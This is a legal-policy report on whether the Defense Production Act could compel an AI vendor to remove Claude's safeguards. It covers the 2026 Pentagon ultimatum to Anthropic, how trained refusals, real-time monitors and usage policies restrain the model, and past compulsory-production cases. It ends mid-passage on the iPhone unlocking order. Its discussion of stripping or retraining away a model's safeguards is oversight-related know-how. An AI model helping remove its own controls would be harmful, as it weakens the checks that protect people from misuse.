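# Can the US Government Use the Defense Production Act to Change an AI Model's Safety Restrictions?

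## The February 2026 ultimatum and the restrictions at issue

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War) threatened to use it against Anthropic, an AI company. The Pentagon already used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under terms that prohibited two uses, and it wanted those limits removed. It never issued a DPA order, but moved instead to exclude Anthropic from defense supply. The lawsuits that followed were about that exclusion, so no court has decided whether the government can use the DPA to change the terms on which a company supplies an AI model, or to change the model itself.

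Most of what the public knows about the ultimatum comes from those lawsuits. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. The two sides disputed very few of the facts in it, but many of those facts, including nearly everything about how Claude works inside military systems, rest on evidence that Anthropic supplied and the government did not rebut.

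### From first use to the demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir Technologies, a government software contractor, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partners' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards alongside it, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

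Throughout this time, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found no sign that the Pentagon saw those terms as a security problem at the time.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the district court's earlier account, the demand covered all versions of Claude, not only the government one. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering,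 from early December until March 4. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an any-lawful-use clause in all of the department's AI contracts, which left Michael less room to negotiate.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits, and its argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. But he argued that current models are not reliable enough to run them, and added that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on the problem.

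Anthropic's concern about surveillance was partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it was mainly about gaps in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that a capable model can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population, and that the law has not caught up with this. A clause permitting all lawful uses would therefore have allowed some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

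In a post quoted by Security Management, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request "simple, common-sense" and wrote that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. He also denied that the department wanted AI weapons that operate without human involvement, so at least one of the two disputed uses was something the Pentagon said it did not want. The denial gave limited assurance because, as the magazine pointed out, the limits on such weapons are the department's own policy, which it can change.

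Michael also raised a more practical complaint. He stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A military would understandably not accept that arrangement in the middle of an operation. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage terms. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms did not suit it.

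### The ultimatum and the three days after it

On February 24, 2026, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. Heck later described the meeting in a sworn declaration, and the government has not disputed her description. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that none would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses.

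If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier could endanger national security systems, and would stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA, designate Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same evening, citing people familiar with the matter.

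Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" accede. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Either threat could put pressure on the company, but the factual claims behind them are hard to reconcile, and Judge Lin later counted the DPA proposal as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic. Amodei also promised a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose to leave, and wrote that until then the models would stay available on the terms Anthropic had proposed, which included the two limits.

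The government chose to exclude Anthropic. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic.

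Both posts made something like a demand for compulsory supply, though neither mentioned the DPA. Trump warned that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply. Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. The district court observed that neither man cited any statute. Amodei had already offered to keep supplying Claude through a transition, so no one had to determine what legal power, if any, supported the two statements.

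Formal designations under two procurement statutes followed in early March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Lin held the exclusion unlawful in August, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

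### What restrains a model such as Claude

Claude is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text a small piece at a time. Its behavior depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets through training instead of writing by hand. During training, computers run the model over huge amounts of text, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training, on selected examples and graded answers, shape how the model responds to requests, including which ones it declines. With access to tools, the model can also run searches or carry out tasks in several steps without a person directing each one.

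Such models sometimes produce answers their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. For this reason, according to the district court, Anthropic puts three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

The first layer of restrictions comes from training. Anthropic uses various techniques, known as alignment, to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Refusals that a model learns this way are part of its weights, not separate code that a developer can switch off, so removing them normally requires further training.

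Real-time safeguards are a second layer around the model. This software detects activity Anthropic considers harmful while the model is running and in some cases intervenes. It is separate from the weights, so an engineer can in principle disconnect it without changing the model.

The remaining layer is the usage policy, an agreement in which customers promise not to use Claude for certain purposes, including applications that Anthropic has not developed it for or thinks it is not ready for.

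Claude Gov has weaker protections. Its only real-time safeguard is a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor cannot affect what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon users is looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, among other work, but not the two disputed uses. Judge Lin wrote that "some" of the three layers exist on Claude Gov, but did not describe its trained-in restrictions. It presumably has some, since the model is itself a product of training.

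The choice of version can matter to a government user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this episode in the litigation, but it involved a product with all three layers in place, not Claude Gov.

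Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's usage policy, which the district court called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the department uses the model. It hands a model over to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and after deployment it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy. The copy does not drift or learn, and Anthropic cannot patch it. To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one and replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

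As far as the record shows, only a contract term kept the Pentagon from using Claude Gov for the two forbidden purposes. The model might also have refused some of these requests because of its training, but nobody established this in court. If Amodei was right about autonomous weapons, the model might have done that job badly, and deleting the contract term would not have improved its performance.

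### Five demands the government might make

"Removing the safeguards" can therefore mean several things, some of which would take the vendor much more work than others. Whether the DPA supports an order probably depends on which of the following the order requires.

1. Faster access to the existing service. The government wants the same model on the same terms, ahead of other customers. The product and the contract terms stay as they are, so the legal dispute would mostly be about whose order comes first.

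2. The same model without the usage policy's limits. Anthropic would have no engineering to do, since the limits exist only on paper. The legal difficulty is whether a power to make a company accept an order includes a power to strike out the conditions on which the company sells.

3. Real-time safeguards switched off. The vendor would have to reconfigure its service, though not the model inside it. A court would have to decide whether a service without its safeguards is the vendor's existing product in another configuration or a product the vendor does not offer.

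4. Retraining to remove trained-in restrictions. The vendor's researchers would have to produce a model that does not yet exist and that the company may think unsafe. An order to create something raises harder questions than an order to deliver something, and because training shapes what a model will say, it also brings in the constitutional protection of speech.

5. Delivery of the weights. With the weights in its own hands, the government could run the model and retrain it without the vendor's help. Here the state would be taking hold of the company's most valuable asset and not just buying its output, so questions of property and compensation come to the front.

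The accounts of the February threat leave some doubt about which of these demands Hegseth meant. According to Heck, whose account the court adopted, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's sources described a threat to use the software "anyway", even if the company did not agree. Both sound like demand 2, which is the most natural reading because the negotiations were about contract language and Claude Gov had no blocking safeguards to switch off. But Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to force "the safeguards' removal", which could also cover demands 3 and 4. The Pentagon had also asked for all versions of Claude, including the commercial one with its blocking software, and Hegseth insisted on "full, unrestricted access" in his February 27 post. An order drafted in those words could have required much more than changes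 to two contract terms.

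## What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Presidents have since used it for purposes including missile production and baby formula deliveries. But the president has only the powers that Congress wrote into the Act, and the most important ones for an AI vendor fit into a single sentence.

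### Three of the seven original titles

The U.S. Congress enacted *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) with seven titles. Three survive: Title I, on priorities and allocations; Title III, on expanding industrial capacity; and Title VII, which holds definitions and other general provisions. The other four allowed the government to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer and real estate credit.

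Those four had all expired by the middle of 1953. The powers over wages, prices and labor disputes ended on April 30 of that year, and the requisition power and the last of the credit controls ended two months later. Congress repealed the expired titles in 2009. The present Act therefore gives the president no general power to take a company's property. A president who wanted a vendor's model weights would have to base the demand on the Act's powers over contracts and distribution.

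Title III allows the government to offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defense. In principle, the government might use it to pay for a model built without certain restrictions, but a company can turn the money down. To compel supply, the government has to use Title I.

### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 101(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)) is the most important sentence for this question, and it gives the president three powers.

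The priority power is the simplest. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require that contracts or orders he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. The power does not cover employment contracts, so an order can bind a company but cannot assign a particular engineer to a job.

Without the acceptance power, a supplier could avoid prioritizing the government's orders by declining them. This power lets the president "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". "Person" here includes companies.

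The president may compel companies to accept orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and that stated purpose makes the extent of the power uncertain. On a narrow reading, the power stops a company from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing the order, but does not let the government dictate what the company sells or on what terms. On a broad reading, a capable company must accept any order the president considers necessary for national defense, whatever the order contains. The purpose phrase favors the narrow reading, since it would be almost redundant on the broad one. The question remains open, however, because nothing in the sentence expressly limits the contents of an order.

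The allocation power has the widest wording. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions ..." as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Someone defending an order to change an AI product would probably point to the words "upon such conditions". But to "allocate" ordinarily means to distribute something that exists, or will exist, among the people who want it. A condition on who gets computing capacity fits that meaning much better than a condition that the supplier first make a different product.

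According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the Commerce Department may use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or when relying on them would severely disrupt ordinary supply for a long time. The rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future government orders, an allotment caps how much of something may go to a given use, and a directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. The definition of a directive could cover almost any command, but a directive is a form of allocation, so it must stay within the power to allocate.

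Title I also has express limits. The government cannot use it to impose wage or price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. Nor can it make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level official to whom he has delegated the decision, authorizes it. Congress wrote no similar limit for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The government could argue that Congress therefore left such work within the president's power, but the argument is weak because a rule about chemical and biological weapons does not show that Congress considered either.

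### Whether software and model access fit the definitions

The DPA does not mention AI models, and its definitions do not list software. The definitions matter mainly for the allocation power, because the priority and acceptance powers apply to "contracts or orders" without restricting what the contracts are for. An agreement to supply Claude is a contract, whether or not Claude counts as a material.

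In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and "items of supply", along with technical information and services ancillary to their use. A copy of a model delivered to the Pentagon could well be a product or an item of supply in the everyday sense. The objection is that the neighboring words mostly describe physical goods, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. The definition also covers technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of some other material, which suggests that Congress was thinking of manuals and know-how, not software as the main thing supplied.

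AI models fit more easily under "services". The term covers any effort needed for, or incidental to, the development, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item", as well as effort for "other national defense programs and activities". A vendor that runs a model on its own servers and sends back answers is providing a service on almost any understanding of the word. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 and the clause about other defense programs in 2009, so the Act is no longer confined to the industrial goods of 1950. "Facilities" are mainly buildings and other structures, plus services relating to their use, so the term would cover a data center but not the model running inside it.

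The president could strengthen the case by designating large language models as essential to the national defense, which would make them a "critical technology" under the Act. Materials that employ a critical technology are "critical technology items", so work on developing and using products built on the models would come more clearly within the definition of services. Hegseth had talked of designating Anthropic as essential to national security, but the Act's definitions provide for designating technologies, not companies. Until 2009, the definitions also let the president designate a "critical industry for national security", but Congress removed that term.

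Any order must also promote the "national defense", which the Act defines very broadly. The definition covers programs for military and energy production or construction, homeland security, space, stockpiling, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. Supplying a model for use in weapons would almost certainly qualify. Domestic surveillance might too, because homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks inside the United States. A vendor would therefore be unlikely to defeat an order by arguing that the Pentagon's purpose was unrelated to national defense. It would do better to argue about what the three powers allow the government to demand.

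### The limit on controlling the civilian market

Section 4511(b) bars the president from using these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes appreciable hardship.

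The statute requires the two findings only for control of general civilian distribution. The Act's history supports this reading, since in 1953 Congress kept the powers for defense production and generally ended their use in the civilian market, except in cases of serious shortage. Some summaries describe a much wider limit. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report on a bill to amend the Act, states that the president may not use the Title I authorities at all without the two findings. If that were correct, every rated order from the Pentagon would need a finding of scarcity, and an order for Claude might fail simply because OpenAI, Google and xAI sell similar models.

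In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump made the required finding that protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources met both criteria. He then authorized the health secretary to decide how to allocate them nationwide, including in the civilian market.

An order to supply the Pentagon with a model for its own use would not control anyone else's supply, even if some commercial customers had to wait. The limit in section 4511(b) could apply if the government started deciding which hospitals, banks or software companies could use the model. Even then, a vendor would have to show that a hosted model is a "material", because the section does not mention services. The vendor and the government might each have to argue against the definition that helps them on other questions.

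### How a rated order works

The government uses the priority and acceptance powers through rated orders. A rated order is a purchase order marked to show that the supplier must accept it and fill it ahead of unrated work, with some exceptions. President Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 divided the Title I powers among several departments. Commerce received everything not assigned to another department, which would include software. Under Commerce's rules, 15 C.F.R. part 700, the Pentagon and a few other agencies can place rated orders for approved defense programs. A contractor that receives one must generally pass the rating on to its suppliers for what it needs to fill the order.

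A valid order has four parts: a priority rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized person's signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the rules. The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, takes precedence over both.

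The supplier then has a limited time to answer. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), from that year's edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, set the limit at 15 working days for a DO order and ten for a DX order. An emergency preparedness order could require an answer in as little as six hours after a disaster, or twelve hours when one was imminent. Commerce amended parts of the rules in July 2024, so a supplier would need to check the current limits. Hegseth's three-day ultimatum was not a rated order, so none of these limits applied to it.

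Under section 700.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, a company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot refuse a rated order on the grounds that unrated orders have already filled its capacity.

A supplier may also refuse an order on certain other grounds, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

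- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item or provides the service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
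- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the Act.

An AI vendor could invoke these grounds by arguing that its usage policy is one of its regularly established terms, and that a retrained model without restrictions is an item it does not supply. The exception for things made only for the company's own use could protect a model that a vendor uses in its research and has never released, although selling a similar service would weaken the claim.

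The protection is not very secure, however, because these grounds for refusal come from a regulation, not from the Act. Commerce can change its rules after allowing at least 30 days for public comment, and in urgent circumstances it can issue a temporary rule before taking comments. The president might also try to bypass the Commerce procedure and issue an order directly. A vendor would answer that the Act requires agencies with delegated Title I powers to set standards and procedures for using them, but it could not be certain of winning. A supplier can ask Commerce for an exception on grounds such as exceptional hardship, but it must normally comply while Commerce considers the request.

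Both the Act and the rules prohibit worse treatment of rated orders. A supplier cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. For allocation orders, the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* compares the supplier's terms with those it used before the order arrived. A vendor therefore could not add a new restriction just because the Pentagon had compelled it to sell. But a ban on worse terms does not obviously entitle the government to better terms than other customers get, and whether it does is the central question in any dispute over a usage policy.

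### An easy case: priority access to a vendor's servers

Faster access to an existing service fits the Act better than any other demand the government might make of an AI vendor. Suppose a military crisis sharply increases the Pentagon's use of a model it already buys under agreed terms. The vendor runs that model on a limited number of specialized chips, and its commercial customers are using nearly all of them.

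The Pentagon could place a DO order for a stated amount of computing capacity, starting on a stated date. The vendor would have to delay commercial work if that would free the capacity. If it had already promised the same chips to another DO customer, it would have to offer the Pentagon the earliest date that does not disrupt that customer's order. A DX rating would put the Pentagon ahead of the DO customer. If the vendor rents its chips from a cloud company, it would pass the rating on, and the cloud company would have to give the order the same preference.

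The details could still cause disputes. Rated orders suit goods with a delivery date better than a continuous service, so the order would have to specify how much capacity the vendor must provide and for how long. If a partner supplies the model, as with Claude Gov, the Pentagon might place its order with the partner, which would then place a rated order with the vendor. The order could also hurt commercial customers whose products depend on the model.

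This kind of order requires no new theory of the DPA, because it changes only which customers the vendor serves first. The government would not have to make the findings about civilian distribution, since it would not be deciding which other customers receive the remaining capacity. But such an order would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted in February 2026.

### The power to demand information

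Title VII gives the president a separate power to collect information. Under section 705, he can require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer or enforce the Act. He can also use this power to study whether US industry can support national defense. Before using it, officials must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The Act restricts publication of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential.

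President Biden used the DPA this way in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order instructed Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report their training plans, their measures to protect model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

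In September 2024, the Commerce Department relied on section 705 to propose a rule requiring regular reports. President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule, and no court ruled on whether the Act supported it.

Executive Order 14110 is the closest the government has come to regulating AI models through the DPA, but it is limited precedent for the February threat. It supports the claim that AI development is part of the industrial base the Act covers. However, a developer could have complied in full without changing its model, safeguards or contract terms. The order required companies to report the results of safety tests and let them decide what to do about poor ones. The power to require a company to disclose what it makes does not imply the power to require it to make something else, and Congress put these subjects in different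 titles of the Act with different wording.

Officials might still use Section 705 to prepare an order, by learning how a vendor's safeguards work and how much effort removing them would take. They could then write a more precise demand and would have better evidence of whether the company was "capable" of meeting it.

### How long the powers last

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done at least 53 times by February 2026. The powers lapsed at the end of September 2025 and returned on November 12. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law* (2025) gives that as the date the president signed a spending law. During the lapse of about six weeks, the government had no general Title I power to use against any vendor.

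The November law extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, so Title I was in force when Hegseth made his threat. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. The president signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Title I now expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

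After expiry, the government could still sue or prosecute a company for a violation committed while the power was in force. The power to obtain information continues for two years after the Act ends, and some provisions never expire, including the ban on giving rated orders worse terms.

Congress has also considered a longer renewal with changes to Title I. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. No senator had introduced a companion bill by August 13.

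The bill's best-known change would require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on all use of Title I. The drafting suggests a narrower condition, because the bill adds it to section 101(b), which covers general civilian distribution, but not to section 101(a), which contains the main grant of power. If the narrower reading is right, the Pentagon could still place an ordinary rated order for an AI model without an emergency. Even if the condition applies to all of Title I, it might not be much of an obstacle, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

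Two less prominent changes could matter as much to AI vendors. The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defense, not merely appropriate. It would also let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up procurement of "critical technologies" under Title I. If an agency could use this power to waive the Commerce rules on rated orders, an AI vendor might lose the right to refuse an order for a product it does not supply.

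## How compulsory orders have been used on products and designs

The wording of section 101(a) does not make clear whether the government can dictate what a company makes, or only whose orders it fills first. Past practice offers limited guidance because the government has seldom used the broader powers, although it routinely uses the priority power, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

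Six episodes are the most useful for judging an order to an AI vendor. Three of them, over steel, Agent Orange and ventilators, involved the DPA or a president who chose not to use it. The other three arose under search and surveillance laws. They are closer to the February dispute in one respect, because the authorities wanted technology companies to make their own products easier to get into.

### The steel mills

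In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike after months of failed bargaining. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers under Sawyer's instructions. The mills kept making the same steel, but Sawyer could now set the terms of employment that the union and the companies had been disputing.

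The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The opinions, which FindLaw publishes, mostly discuss where the power to give such an order could come from. The DPA still had a requisition power in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it, and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied instead on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that neither allowed him to take private property to keep production going, and that only Congress could authorize that. The union then went on strike for 53 days.

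Later courts have relied mostly on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three groups by how they relate to the will of Congress. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorization, and a court should then give him "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation". When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president's authority is uncertain. His power is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson put Truman's action in the third group because Congress had already set other procedures for taking over plants and Truman had used none of them.

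A DPA order to an AI vendor would have a much stronger legal basis than Truman's, provided that section 101(a) covers what the order demands. The government would cite Jackson on this point. A vendor would answer that if the section does not cover the demand, the president cannot rely on his military powers instead. It could add that Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse, an argument that would help most against a demand for model weights. The government could reply that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding it. A court might well accept that, but the president would still need some other source for the power.

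*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, argues that an order to supply AI without its built-in controls raises *Youngstown* questions that an ordinary supply order does not. This seems right only to the extent that the DPA does not authorize an order to supply AI without those controls. If it does, *Youngstown* is no obstacle, and the vendor would have to rely on constitutional rights that also bind Congress.

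*Youngstown* counts more directly against the social media posts of February 27, 2026, in which Trump and Hegseth demanded Anthropic's continued help without citing a statute. Under that ruling, a president who wants to compel an unwilling company to supply the government needs a statute. Jackson asked whether the executive could respond to lawful disagreements in the supply of its forces by seizing a facility "for operation upon Government-imposed terms", and he plainly thought it could not do so on its own authority.

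### Agent Orange and the ventilators

The DPA order most like a demand for a redesigned AI model was for Agent Orange, a mixture of two herbicides that the US military sprayed during the Vietnam War to strip the leaves from forests where enemy troops could hide. The mixture could contain more or less dioxin, an extremely toxic substance, depending on how a company made it.

After the Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid, the government invoked the DPA and required it to supply Agent Orange under two contracts, dated April 1967 and May 1968, according to Schall's (1994) opinion for a federal appeals court, *Hercules Incorporated, Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee*. The opinion says the government provided the formula and specifications without any input from Thompson. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) adds that the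 specifications covered how to manufacture and package the defoliant.

It is less clear whether Thompson was already making the product when the order came. It had produced both ingredients during the 1950s and 1960s. But at the US Supreme Court oral argument in *Hercules, Incorporated, et al., Petitioners v. United States* (1995), its lawyer, Carter Phillips, said that the company had stopped making such herbicides before the order, and that Mr. Thompson went to the Defense Department and begged to be let off. No court made a finding on this account, which is an advocate's. If it is accurate, the government used the DPA to make a company resume a line of business it had left.

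Vietnam veterans and their families began suing the manufacturers in 1979, alleging that dioxin had caused cancers, miscarriages and birth defects. The companies settled for $180 million in 1984, on the day the trial was due to begin. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million. Hercules, a larger producer that also said it had supplied Agent Orange under the DPA, paid about $18.8 million. Both companies then asked the government to reimburse their settlement payments and legal costs.

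The companies lost at every level, ending with a six-to-two US Supreme Court ruling in *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996). Their contracts did not expressly promise to cover claims by third parties, so they had to show that the government had implicitly promised to do so. The Court agreed that a buyer who dictates specifications implicitly promises that a supplier who follows them will be able to perform the contract, but it refused to extend that to a promise to pay for injuries long afterward. It also thought it unlikely that any contracting officer had agreed to an open-ended commitment, since federal law bars officials from promising money that Congress has not appropriated. Finally, it found that the DPA's liability shield was not a promise of reimbursement.

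So the companies bore the cost of a product that at least one of them had been compelled to make. They might have avoided that cost by going to trial instead of settling. Nearly 300 plaintiffs stayed out of the settlement, and the manufacturers defeated their claims. They ultimately won because a contractor is protected when it follows the government's specifications and knows no more than the government about the dangers. Phillips said his clients had faced a $40 billion claim and "blinked". He also told the Court that a company under a DPA order can ask for a promise of reimbursement but has no leverage to get one, and that the government sets the price after looking at the company's costs.

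Thompson is the best historical example for the government, and a lawyer defending an order to retrain a model would surely cite it. The government made an unwilling company produce a hazardous product to a formula the company had not chosen, and the Supreme Court described the compulsion without suggesting that it was unlawful. However, Thompson complied, and the later litigation was about who should pay. *Hercules* does not settle whether the DPA authorized the order, because nobody asked the courts to decide that.

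A technical difference also weakens the comparison. The government gave Thompson a recipe for mixing two chemicals that the company knew how to make, but the Pentagon has no recipe for a version of Claude without its trained-in restrictions. An order to remove them would require Anthropic to do the design work itself. Its researchers would have to work out what training to change, and then find out whether the new model was still reliable enough to use.

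Hercules also had some freedom to make its product safer. After learning of the health risks in 1965, it changed its production method to eliminate dioxin, and its output from 1966 to 1970 had no measurable contamination. It still met the military's specifications, which casts doubt on Phillips's claim that they ensured dioxin would be present. An AI vendor ordered to remove a particular safeguard would have much less freedom, because the specification would require the safeguard's removal.

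General Motors had never made ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing, but it had started work on them before the government ordered it to in 2020. The order is therefore a less clear case of compelling something new than it first appears. On March 20, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, GM and Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer near Seattle, announced that they would work together to increase production of Ventec's machines. GM's staff began lining up suppliers and preparing an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On March 27 the two companies said they expected to ship ventilators from the plant as early as April.

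They did not yet have a federal contract, and the administration was still negotiating quantity and price with GM. Later on March 27, President Trump complained that GM was "wasting time" and signed a memorandum under the DPA. It directed the health secretary to require GM to accept, perform and prioritize orders for as many ventilators as the secretary considered appropriate. GM responded that its commitment to the project had never wavered. On April 8, the health department announced a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, which GM completed around the end of August.

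The government can cite the GM order as an example of a president using the acceptance power on a named company for a product outside its normal business. The order fits the view, which Baker attributes to the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker doubts that the DPA's text goes that far. The GM order does not settle the disagreement because GM never challenged it. GM would also have struggled to argue that ventilators were an item it did not supply, because it had already publicly committed to making them.

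The order to GM probably affected mainly the bargaining over quantity, price and timing. Like the ultimatum to Anthropic, it came in the middle of a negotiation. But GM and the administration wanted the same ventilator. Ventec had designed it, regulators had already cleared the design it was based on, and the order did not require anyone to remove an alarm or a pressure limit. Anthropic objected to the uses themselves, and an order would have had to override that objection.

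### Software to unlock iPhones

In February 2016 the FBI wanted to read the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier. The phone's software added delays between wrong passcode guesses and could erase the data after ten wrong guesses. At the government's request, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply software that would disable the automatic erasure, remove the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

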